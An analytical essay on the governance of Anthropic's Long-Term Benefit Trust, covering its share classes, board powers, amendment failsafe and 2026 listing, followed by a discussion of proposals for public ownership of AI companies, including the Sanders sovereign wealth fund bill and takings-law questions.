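An early version of Anthropic's trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", appeared in the company's first investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to rework it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the final design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They drafted the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know it well but are not neutral.

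Anthropic amended its charter to create a new share class, Class T, and gave all of it to the trust. The shares carried the right to elect and remove one of the company's five directors at first, then two, then three. Each step would take effect after a set time or once the company had raised a set amount, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. Anthropic phased in the trust's power because it believed that a young company runs best with simple governance and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. Investors received their own board seat at the same time.

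Anthropic can issue billions of new shares without diluting the trust's right to choose directors, because that right attaches to board seats rather than to a percentage of the votes. A company could still weaken such a right by adding seats for other people to fill, so a well-drafted charter guarantees a majority of the board instead of a fixed number of directors. The 2026 prospectus describes the trust's directors as a majority of the authorised board.

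#### A trust without beneficiaries

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can take the trustees to court for neglecting their duties. Anthropic's trustees must use their powers to further the company's own aim, which is to combine the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects.

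Somebody other than a beneficiary must then be able to enforce the trust, and Delaware law lets the drafters choose who. Morley and colleagues report that the trust agreement names the company and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They might sue trustees who were too hostile to profits, but they don't have much reason to sue trustees who were too friendly to management, which is the failure that would worry the public. A state attorney general can usually enforce a charitable trust, but the statute that Anthropic used covers trusts for non-charitable purposes.

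#### Choosing and informing the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Trustees serve one-year terms and, like the boards of many non-profit hospitals, elect their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, but the trustees make the final choice.

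The trustees may ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse some requests, for instance to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid an expense far out of proportion to the request's value. The charter also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, says these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Notice does not let the trust block an action, but it gives the trust time to act through its directors.

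#### Three ways to change the trust

The 2023 design allowed the trustees and the shareholders to amend the trust together. The trustees and the directors could also amend it together, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. This limit made sense because the trustees could then have chosen directors who would agree to any amendment they wanted.

The remaining route lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and explained that few people get a new institution right at the first attempt. Its lawyers presented it as protection for shareholders against the trustees.

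### When the trust gained its majority

On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, puts the promised deadline for this majority at September 2027, so it came well over a year early. He still gives only a qualified yes ("Kinda") to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

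The trust soon lost its majority. By then it filled four of the board's seven seats, but Jay Kreps, who held one of them, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to loops, which left three trust directors (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Narasimhan) and three others (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected). The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

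The trust's directors therefore outnumbered the other directors for seven weeks at most before the seat fell vacant. They had no majority when the company amended its charter in September to prepare for the listing. The trust could have restored its majority by electing a director, so management did not cause this weakness.

The trustees have changed even faster. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four in late October, with a fifth seat vacant. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is the only one left from 2023. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, joined in June and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October, so both had served less than half a year when Anthropic went public. Anthropic (2026) had announced another trustee, the former California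 judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, in January, but he was no longer a trustee by the time of the filing.

### The five share classes after the listing

Anthropic listed in November 2026 with five classes of share. Only Class A and Class N carry a claim on its profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, and 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
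| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors, but generally has no other vote | No |

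In September, Anthropic merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, which did not change the trust's power. Partners such as Amazon hold Class N shares, which they cannot vote. These shares normally become voting Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

#### The founders' share

The co-founders' company, Founder LLC, holds the Class F share, the fixed-vote share that new issues cannot dilute. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains from the final prospectus how its weight adjusts. For any general vote, the number of votes it casts is:

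Class F votes = (50.1 ÷ 49.9) × Class A votes

If investors hold 10 billion Class A votes, the single founders' share counts for about 10.04 billion.

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC and a majority normally decides, so four of the seven can direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Some decisions need more than a majority. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the 50.1% is generally split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The founders cannot tie if all seven vote yes or no, so deadlock would become more likely if one left or abstained.

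The founders also own Class A shares, which each may vote as they like. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings from the revised prospectus that total 1.7 billion shares, or roughly a tenth of the company. If all seven founders voted all their shares the same way, they would have at least about 55% of the general vote.

Lichtenberg notes that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. Donating the pledged 80% would therefore take away almost none of the founders' control.

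#### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share has no end date, but a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. When the transition ends, the company takes back the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Class A shareholders would then decide general questions and elect the directors the trust does not choose.

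The trust would keep its right to choose the majority, since the Class T share has no such trigger. But the board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors would come up for election each year. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove directors of such a board only for cause, such as misconduct. Unless the charter gives the trust a wider power of removal, the trust would lose its fastest way to correct a bad appointment just as it became the most powerful party in the company.

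### Who could dismiss the chief executive

No shareholder can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, because he works for the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that the trust cannot dismiss him directly either, because it can only elect and remove directors. According to the prospectus, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy.

The trust can still get the company's leader dismissed. When all four of its seats are filled, the directors it elected can outvote the other three. If they refuse to dismiss the leader, the trust can replace them with four people who think the company needs a new one. It cannot order directors to vote that way, because they must use their own judgment and owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

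A vacancy makes it harder for the trust's directors to remove Amodei, because a motion that splits the board three to three fails. Amodei could not use his casting vote to save his own job, given the conflict of interest. If he took no part in the meeting, the three trust directors would outnumber the other two. If he attended but abstained, they would probably need a fourth vote. Trustees who expected a confrontation would therefore benefit from filling the empty seat first.

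The founders' 50.1% gives them less power over the board than it might seem to. Any four of them can normally replace the directors whom the trust does not elect, including Amodei, but they cannot remove the trust's directors. His co-founders could therefore remove him from the board, and the trust's directors could end his employment as chief executive, but he could keep either position after losing the other. Public investors can do neither, and according to the prospectus they generally cannot affect the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

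Even if a board can dismiss a chief executive, the dismissal may not last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later under pressure from Microsoft, other investors and the company's staff, many of whom owned valuable shares. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, worried investors and clients then called Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, who told them that the same thing could not happen at his company.

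His confidence has some basis. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, while Anthropic's must consider those profits and would find it harder to justify a step that surprised every investor. But employees and suppliers hold large stakes in Anthropic too. If a dismissal threatened the share price or the next delivery of computing power, they would have the same reasons to resist it as their counterparts at OpenAI had.

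### Who could amend the charter or remove the trust

The trust's four directors can stop an ordinary change to the charter by declining to propose it. If the board proposes it, Founder LLC can approve it without any votes from the public, so Anthropic can normally amend its charter when most directors and four founders agree.

Those two groups might even be able to end Anthropic's status as a benefit corporation. Delaware used to require two-thirds of the votes for this, but since 2020 the ordinary procedure has been enough unless the charter requires more. The directors the trust chooses are the main obstacle to such a change, and that is a good reason to have them.

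The trust's own rights have stronger protection. Under the general rule on class votes, an amendment that harmed the Class T share would need the trust's consent. In a post on the September charter, loops found that Anthropic could convert Class T into ordinary shares only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed, and found nothing in the charter that would let other shareholders overrule the trust.

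That seems to conflict with the failsafe that Anthropic and its lawyers described in 2023. The most likely explanation, which loops also favours, is that the override is in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by 7 October. Shareholders with a large enough majority could perhaps get around the lock in the charter by changing the agreement to bring in new trustees, who could then consent to whatever the shareholders wanted.

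#### How large a majority?

The supermajority is reportedly 85%, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor its lawyers' account gives the figure. If it is correct, and if the founders' share counts in full, the founders could not remove the trust alone. With about 55% of the vote, they would need another 30 percentage points, or two-thirds of everyone else's votes.

Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and came to a more worrying view, that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The prospectus says that Class E, the employees' class, votes only on limited matters. If these include changes to the trust, the employees could supply the votes that the founders lack, and outside investors' views might not matter. Class E disappears together with the founders' share, which fits this reading but does not prove it.

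On that reading, the failsafe, which in 2023 protected Anthropic's investors against trustees who might misuse their position, would now let the company's leaders and staff remove the body that supervises them. Employees may well care more about safety than outside investors do, and managers would have to persuade a great many of them. But employees also own shares and depend on the founders for their careers, so they are not independent judges of a dispute between the founders and the trust.

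In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a law paper that argues Anthropic's structure is preferable to OpenAI's, even though a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the trust. The paper did not credit Anthropic with resolving the conflict between mission and money. An agreed exit gives investors less need to break an arrangement by threats, because they know the terms on which they can end it. This advantage is smaller if the people who can use the exit are not the investors.

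### Has the trust changed any decisions?

The trust most clearly affects who sits on the board. In October, both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and former White House official Liddell, were trust appointees. Netflix co-founder Hastings was the lead independent director. If management wanted to release a model that worried the committee, two people appointed by neither the founders nor investors would be among the first to hear about it.

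It is much harder to show that the company behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's board chose the original trustees for their understanding of AI's risks, and those trustees chose their successors in consultation with the company. People selected this way will often agree with management. When they do, an outsider cannot tell whether the trust persuaded the managers or merely approved what they had already decided. Managers may also drop a plan because they expect the trust's directors to object, and voting records would not show that influence.

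A decision that cost Anthropic money, and that the trust's directors passed despite management's opposition, would be good evidence that the trust constrains the company. Favourable remarks by trustees in the company's own publications are much weaker evidence, as are safety measures that the founders wanted anyway, since they would probably have taken them without a trust. If a minority of trustees resigned publicly because they were refused information, that would be strong evidence that the trust does not constrain the company.

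The vacancy counts against the idea that the trust is vigilant. If the trustees had considered their majority essential, they probably would not have let it lapse for almost five months while the company prepared the largest change in its ownership so far. They may have been searching for an exceptional candidate, or may have trusted the other directors enough not to hurry, but in either case they did not act as if they might need the majority at short notice.

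### Too weak, or answerable to nobody?

Some critics think the trust has too little power. The directors it chooses supervise the people who run Anthropic but do not run the company, and two of its trustees have limited time because they also head other organisations. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely. He also regards the trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body. That description is fair, since the trust's best-known member is an economist. The first trustees had more experience with AI risk than the current ones.

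Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which lets it skip some of the usual requirements for independent directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. The trust was created to make the board more independent, but here it has allowed an executive to take a seat that the usual rules would have reserved for an independent director.

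Other critics object to a handful of private individuals having so much power at all. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trust and Founder LLC can together elect every director, and that members of the public gain no real influence by buying shares or paying for Claude. Nobody outside the trust elects the trustees, and the public cannot remove or sue them. As of early October, the public also could not read the agreement that sets out the trustees' duties. loops also found signs that the trust is party to a private voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trust may appoint.

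These objections conflict, because making the trust harder to overrule would satisfy the first group of critics but alarm the second. The designers say they tried to balance the two risks. In their view, yearly terms keep trustees under review by their peers, the failsafe protects shareholders from trustees who go badly wrong, and the rising supermajority makes the trust harder to undo as AI becomes more powerful. Morley and colleagues call the trust a "modest experiment", and Anthropic said in 2023 that it was not ready to offer the trust as an example for others.

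Anthropic separately defends the seven founders' power by describing them in its filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warns in the filing that it may take decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests. If the main danger is pressure from investors for quick profits, a founders' majority and a trust both protect against it, and the founders know far more about the technology than the trustees.

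That defence is weaker when the danger comes from the founders. They are among the largest shareholders, have spent years competing with other laboratories, and may misjudge a risk in good faith, as anyone might. The trust is useful to the public mainly when its trustees disagree with the founders, which is also when an override by founders and employees would do the most damage.

The designers' reply also does not close the enforcement gap. Only the company, its shareholders or the other trustees can use the checks on trustees that Morley and colleagues describe. Anthropic could have given an outside enforcer, such as a public official or an independent charity, the right to see the trust's records and go to court. That would have made the trustees answerable to someone with a reason to object when they were too lenient, without taking any of the shareholders' profits.

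## Giving the public shares in AI companies

Shareholders can vote, collect dividends and sue directors. Neither a windfall clause nor Anthropic's trust gives members of the public any of these rights, and one response is to make them shareholders.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed giving the public shares in large companies across the whole American economy in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Every company above a certain size would pay a yearly tax in its own shares, equal to 2.5% of its market value. Landowners would pay, in dollars, 2.5% of the value of their private land. Both taxes would go into an "American Equity Fund", which would pay every adult citizen each year, according to minami's *Summary* of the essay.

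A tax paid in shares avoids the hardest part of taxing wealth, which is valuing it. A company that hands over 2.5% of its shares has paid 2.5% of its value, whatever that value is. The public's stake would build up slowly. If a company gave a public fund new shares equal to 2.5% of the enlarged total every year, the fund would own 22% of the company after ten years and about half after 27, or less if it sold shares to pay citizens.

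Altman defended the idea at a seminar, published as GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). When asked how growth could include everyone, he answered, "Make everybody an owner." He said around half of Americans owned no shares or land, and he doubted that a capitalist society could last if most people did not share in the gains. He would have liked a wealth tax on individuals but thought it too hard to administer. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, liked the principle but worried that people might avoid tax by moving their money into gold, art and yachts. Altman also told the audience to trust his technological predictions more than his economic ones.

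### The argument for ownership

Supporters of public shares begin their argument with how companies build AI. The findings of U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describe AI as a public resource whose value comes from books, songs, code, research and conversations produced over generations. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who developed the idea behind the bill, argue in *Sharing the Algorithm* that everyone has an equal claim on the words, faces and voices that companies collected, so a remedy for the whole society suits the harm better than separate lawsuits. They point to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that settled a class action by giving the people affected a 23% stake. That negotiated settlement shows that shares can compensate people for their data, but not that a government may demand them.

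*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, replies that nearly everything people make draws on earlier knowledge, including houses and refrigerators. It argues that if a company did copy someone's work illegally, the writer or musician should sue for damages, because a government fund would keep the money and leave that person with nothing extra. This is a good objection to treating common knowledge as a complete justification for public shares. The argument from common knowledge also doesn't determine how large the public's share should be, since it supports taking 2.5% a year as well as it supports taking half the company at once.

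The second argument is that public shares would give citizens part of the income that moves away from wages if machines do more of the work. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes an economy in which wealth goes mostly to those who "own the robots" while the value of labour falls. Governments that rely on taxing wages would then lose revenue just as more people needed help. Gale agreed with Altman that raising income tax would be a poor response, because much of it falls on labour.

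The public also gains from a company's success sooner by owning shares than by taxing profits. Technology companies often report losses for years while they grow, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz note, but a public shareholder gains as soon as the share price rises.

A public fund that owns shares also loses when their price falls. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that the companies would bear the losses in a fall and the federal government would not. The government would lose no money that it had paid in, but a fund that owned half of the shares would bear half of the loss, which would affect citizens who had come to depend on its payments.

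### OpenAI's wealth fund and the 5% offer

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggests, among other policies, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in growth driven by AI. According to The Decoder, the fund would buy diversified, long-term assets in AI companies and in the wider economy. OpenAI also warned in the paper that the gains might concentrate in a few firms, and named itself as an example.

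This differs importantly from Altman's 2021 plan. A diversified fund would do well if AI made the whole economy richer, even if OpenAI failed, so it is a sensible way to protect people's incomes. But it would give the public little say in any single laboratory, because its holding in each company would be small. OpenAI describes its ideas as early and exploratory, and the paper does not commit the company to any of them.

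The Financial Times reported that Altman later suggested giving 5% of OpenAI to a fund that would pay dividends to the government and citizens. He also said every leading AI company should do the same. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* criticises the proposal. At November's valuations, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion and 5% of Anthropic about $75 billion.

The blogger calls a 5% stake a bad bargain whether or not AI justifies the excitement, because it will be worth little if AI disappoints and won't cover the damage to everyone else if AI transforms the economy. The second argument is stronger, since a free stake can't leave the public worse off just by falling in value. The public could be worse off if the government gave up something in return, such as stricter rules, and making the offer to the officials who would write those rules invites that suspicion.

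### What the Sanders bill would do

Sanders announced his plan in early June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 4825, on 18 June. In a Senate speech on 1 June, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, he described it as a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock, which he called "far more valuable" than their profits. The bill is more complicated than that description.

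#### Which companies it covers

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from its AI business. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, or roughly $200 million every two days.

AI business includes four kinds of activity:

- running AI data centres
- making chips, computers, networking equipment or storage for those centres, or for training or running models at scale
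- developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a figure the Treasury would update every year
- researching or making advanced robots

Sanders' plan would require a warehouse-robot maker with $250 million in sales to give up half of its stock, although he speaks of "the largest AI companies". Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the large number of companies among the plan's practical problems. Sanders' estimate of a $7 trillion fund also depends on including so many companies. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together be worth about $1.4 trillion at November's prices, a fifth of the total. The rest would have to come from chipmakers, cloud providers and others.

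Many of those companies have other businesses, and the bill would force them to separate those from their AI work. Within 90 days, an AI company would have to stop running or financing any other kind of business and leave any corporate group with non-AI businesses. It could not share a director or officer with a company outside AI, so Vas Narasimhan, for example, would have to choose between running Novartis and sitting on Anthropic's board. Ninety days is very little time to divide a company the size of Google or Microsoft, and the tax would be due at the deadline even if the division was unfinished.

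#### How the transfer works

The company would pay by issuing the government enough new shares to give it a 50% stake. A company with a million shares would issue another million, and someone who owned 10% would then own 5%. In an ordinary funding round, the new investors' cash makes up for the dilution, but here the company would receive nothing, so each old share would lose about half its value.

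The "one-time" tax would then apply again whenever the company issued shares, including shares for staff. The fund would receive one free share for each new share sold to an investor, so its stake would stay at 50% through every round. This would make the stake fully non-dilutable, at the expense of the existing private owners.

Suppose that after the first transfer the company is worth $1 trillion, split equally between the fund and private owners. It then raises $100 billion from new investors at a fair price, which brings its value to $1.1 trillion. The new investors own $100 billion of that, and the tax keeps the fund's stake at half, or $550 billion, so the original private owners are left with $450 billion. Every dollar the company raises by selling shares moves 50 cents from them to the fund. Borrowing would not trigger the tax, so companies would have a reason to take on more debt.

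The government would receive half of every class of shares, whatever the company's charter says, so a company could not satisfy the tax with a special class of non-voting shares. At Anthropic, a single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the directors. Read literally, the bill would require Anthropic to issue a second Class T share to the fund. The trust and the fund would then have equal votes, and if they backed different candidates for one of those seats, neither candidate would be elected. Under Delaware law, directors normally stay in office until their successors are elected, so a deadlock would favour the sitting directors.

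The seven founders would lose more. They now have at least about 55% of the voting power if they all agree. That would fall by roughly half, and the fund would have 50% of the general vote.

#### The commission, its votes and its directors

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would manage the fund. The president would nominate its seven members and the Senate would confirm them. Four would come from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from the Speaker of the House's lists. Five seats would go to people with backgrounds in labour, managing large funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four members could belong to one party.

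Commission members would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in AI companies, come straight from a job at one, or take such a job for five years after leaving. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, compares the commission with the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, which can set interest rates without the president's approval.

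The commissioners would be less independent than the governors of the Federal Reserve, who have staggered 14-year terms. The commissioners' terms would be much shorter, and the bill doesn't stagger them. If the first seven took office together, a later president could replace all seven at once. Leaders of the majority would write the lists, and senior members of the minority would have to be consulted about only some of the seats, although Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan. The protection against removal would also depend on courts accepting that Congress may limit the president's power to dismiss officials.

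The commission would vote the fund's shares and place as many directors as it could on each company's board. The fund would have half of the votes, just short of a majority, so the other shareholders could block the commission if all of them voted together. But many small shareholders never vote, so in a company with one class of shares and the usual voting rules, the commission could probably elect the entire board.

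Its directors would have to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of shareholders' returns, and no shareholder could sue them for it. The bill also explicitly overrides the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. Directors would have to keep the company solvent but not make it very profitable, even though the fund's payments to citizens would depend on its value.

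Another clause of the bill makes it harder to use the shares for safety, because it forbids the commission to vote them in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", and an owner of half of every laboratory seems well placed to do that. But a vote to pause a dangerous kind of training at both OpenAI and Anthropic would probably break the rule. The commission could vote for a pause at only one of them, but that would give the other an advantage. The clause has a good purpose, since a common owner might otherwise reduce competition and raise prices. An exception for safety measures would keep most of that benefit.

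#### Payments from the fund

The bill "authorizes" annual spending equal to 5% of the fund's average value, minus the fund's costs. Under American budget law, an authorization permits spending but doesn't provide the money, so Congress would still have to pass a separate appropriation before anyone was paid. Congress could choose direct payments, health care, housing or other uses. Sanders mentions a payment of more than $1,000 a person, which a $7 trillion fund could support if Congress spent the full 5% on direct payments.

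Finding the cash could be difficult, because shares produce cash only when the company pays a dividend or the owner sells. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is close to paying large dividends. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell shares, although the commission could choose to. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. Regular sales would reduce the fund's influence unless they were small or dividends covered most of the payments, although Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that the fund could sell regularly without reducing it.

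#### The bill's prospects

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, but reported wider support for sharing AI profits with the public. The November elections could not help this version pass, because it lapses if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027. Sanders would then have to introduce it again. Until January 2029, it would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

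### The administration's talks and other proposals

Trump showed interest in public funds before the dispute over AI companies began. In February 2025 he ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to plan a sovereign wealth fund within 90 days, but they had released no details by June 2026, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026).

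After Sanders announced his plan, Altman met him and supported some public ownership, though well below 50%. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, Trump then said he liked the idea too, and he and Altman soon indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary arrangement. The main public account of these talks, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (28 August 2026), records that Trump had reportedly discussed government stakes with the industry and that no details were public as of July. When Anthropic listed in November, none of its five share classes was for the government.

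Bearer-Friend and Polcz oppose a voluntary deal. They expect it to produce non-voting shares, or a contract for part of the revenue, on terms that officials negotiate in private. They warn that this president or the next could cancel the contract, and that the companies might get weaker regulation in exchange. These are predictions about terms that nobody has published, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz have an interest in the comparison because they designed the rival plan. Their worry about cancellation is still reasonable, since a contract between a company and an agency is easier to change than an act of Congress.

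The American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* objects to both approaches from the other side of the political spectrum. The group notes that this would be the first time the federal government took direct stakes in an industry's most dominant firms, and it fears that officials would protect those firms from newer competitors.

Anthropic has supported public ownership in general terms. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes its proposal for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI", and Sanders lists the company among the industry supporters of such a fund. This listing overstates their agreement, because a company can favour a wealth fund without favouring the transfer of half its stock. The Congressional Research Service more cautiously describes the policy papers of Anthropic and OpenAI as supporting broadly shared prosperity,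 with a wealth fund as one possible method. In October, Anthropic set aside 5% of its own shares, the same percentage Altman offered, but they are held in a Public Benefit Fund that Anthropic owns, not by a public body.

Interest in public stakes extends beyond Washington. Governor Gavin Newsom of California has made his own proposal for sharing AI's gains, but he leaves office in January 2027, so its future depends on his successor and the state legislature. India's government is reportedly interested in a stake in Sarvam AI, an Indian developer of language models. A government that invests in a young domestic company is usually trying to help it grow, while the American proposals concern companies that are already enormous.

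### Four ways to acquire the shares

A government can receive shares as a gift, tax companies in stock, buy shares, or demand them in return for public support.

| Route | Does the company have to agree? | What the public gives | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | Yes | Nothing, at least openly | Directors must justify it to shareholders |
| Tax in stock | No | Nothing | Limits on takings and on direct taxes |
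| Purchase | Normally yes | The market price | Congress must provide the money |
| Exchange for support | Yes, though it may be under pressure | Grants, loans, contracts or permission to export | The agency needs legal authority for the deal |

Even a gift, which sounds like the simplest of these options, would require directors to show that giving away $62.5 billion of stock serves the company, and OpenAI has no taxable profit against which the gift could be judged modest. The easiest justification would be that the government will treat the company better, but the more firmly the board relied on that, the more the gift would look like payment for a favour. Directors of a public benefit corporation could cite its public purpose instead. Congress would probably still have to act before citizens received any money, because the Constitution requires an appropriation for payments from the Treasury.

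Buying shares raises the fewest constitutional questions, but it is the most expensive route. Half of Anthropic would have cost about $750 billion at the listing valuation. In 2026, Britain started a £500 million (about $675 million) AI fund. That would buy roughly 0.05% of OpenAI, but the fund is for domestic start-ups, where it can secure a meaningful stake. China has also invested early. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of Chinese AI firms that had venture funding from both the state and private investors. The state invested first in 71% of them. Those investments often give the government a say in decisions.

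The Trump administration has mostly obtained claims on companies by giving them something in return. The Commerce Department has invested $8.9 billion in Intel and $150 million in xLight, a semiconductor company, among others, and has announced plans to take stakes in quantum computing and chip firms. Other companies have reportedly promised part of their revenue in exchange for permission to export.

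An exchange works well when a company needs what the government has. Intel needed the money, but $8.9 billion would buy only about 0.7% of OpenAI at its November valuation. To get 5% of a company that size, the government would need to offer something more valuable than a grant, such as access to power and land for data centres or a very large defence contract. Warrants would suit such a deal, and requiring a company to issue them is easier to defend when it can turn down the help and owe nothing.

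### Is a tax in stock an unlawful taking?

Congress can tax, but under the Fifth Amendment the government may not take private property for public use without "just compensation", which normally means its market value. If a court classed the Sanders transfer as a taking, the government would have to pay trillions of dollars for the shares. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill's constitutionality, but does not predict who would win.

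The Volokh Conspiracy's post argues against the plan on the grounds that shares are property, so seizing half of someone's shares is a taking. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the Supreme Court found a taking when New York required a landlord to give up a small piece of roof for cable equipment. According to the post, calling the transfer a tax should not change this, or the government could take over a house by demanding the tax in the form of rights to use it. The post adds that an ordinary tax leaves the owner in charge, whereas Sanders openly wants the public to have a say in running the companies.

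The post appeared two weeks before the bill's text, which gives Sanders a new reply. The company would issue new shares, so existing shareholders would keep all their shares. As Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue, this dilutes the value of the old shares without confiscating them.

That distinction may matter to a court, but it makes no difference to the shareholder. Someone with 100 of a company's million shares ends up with the same fraction whether the government takes 50 of them or orders the company to issue a million more.

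Bearer-Friend and Polcz's better argument is that governments have long collected taxes in kind. In *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court let Maryland take a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the Court accepted that a government may seize property to cover an unpaid tax, as long as it keeps no more than the taxpayer owes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that if shells are acceptable because they are ordinary articles of commerce, shares should be too.

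They acknowledge that the hardest part is fungibility, or whether one unit is as good as another. Courts are more likely to see a tax when the government takes money or something like it, and a taking when it demands one specific thing. Investors treat listed shares almost as cash, but no court has decided whether that makes them enough like money. OpenAI's shares have no public market. Anthropic's Class T share has no market at all, and its only value is the power to choose directors. The clause that gives the government half of every class protects the public's control, but it also makes the transfer look less like a payment of money, and less like Maryland's collection of oyster shells, which gave the state no vote in the businesses that supplied them.

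Glogower (2024), a scholar of tax law, identifies three further signs of a taking in the cases. The first is that the government singles out one owner instead of a broad group. The bill covers a whole industry, which helps Sanders's case, although a few companies would supply most of the value. The second is that the charge attaches to a particular piece of property. The bill's charge attaches to each company's own stock, which helps his opponents. The third is that the money has a narrow purpose. The fund's purposes range from health care to the environment and are close to the general welfare that taxes normally serve, but its voting power is meant more narrowly to steer AI companies.

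The challengers seem to have the stronger case against this version, mainly because it would transfer so much control. A tax of a few per cent in ordinary listed shares, with the option to pay cash, would be much easier to defend. It would be closer to Altman's 2021 plan than to the Sanders bill, and would give the public a smaller say.

### Is it a direct tax?

A court could accept that the transfer is a tax and still strike it down. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. Income taxes have been exempt since the Sixteenth Amendment of 1913, and the rule does not cover excise taxes, which fall on an activity such as selling or manufacturing.

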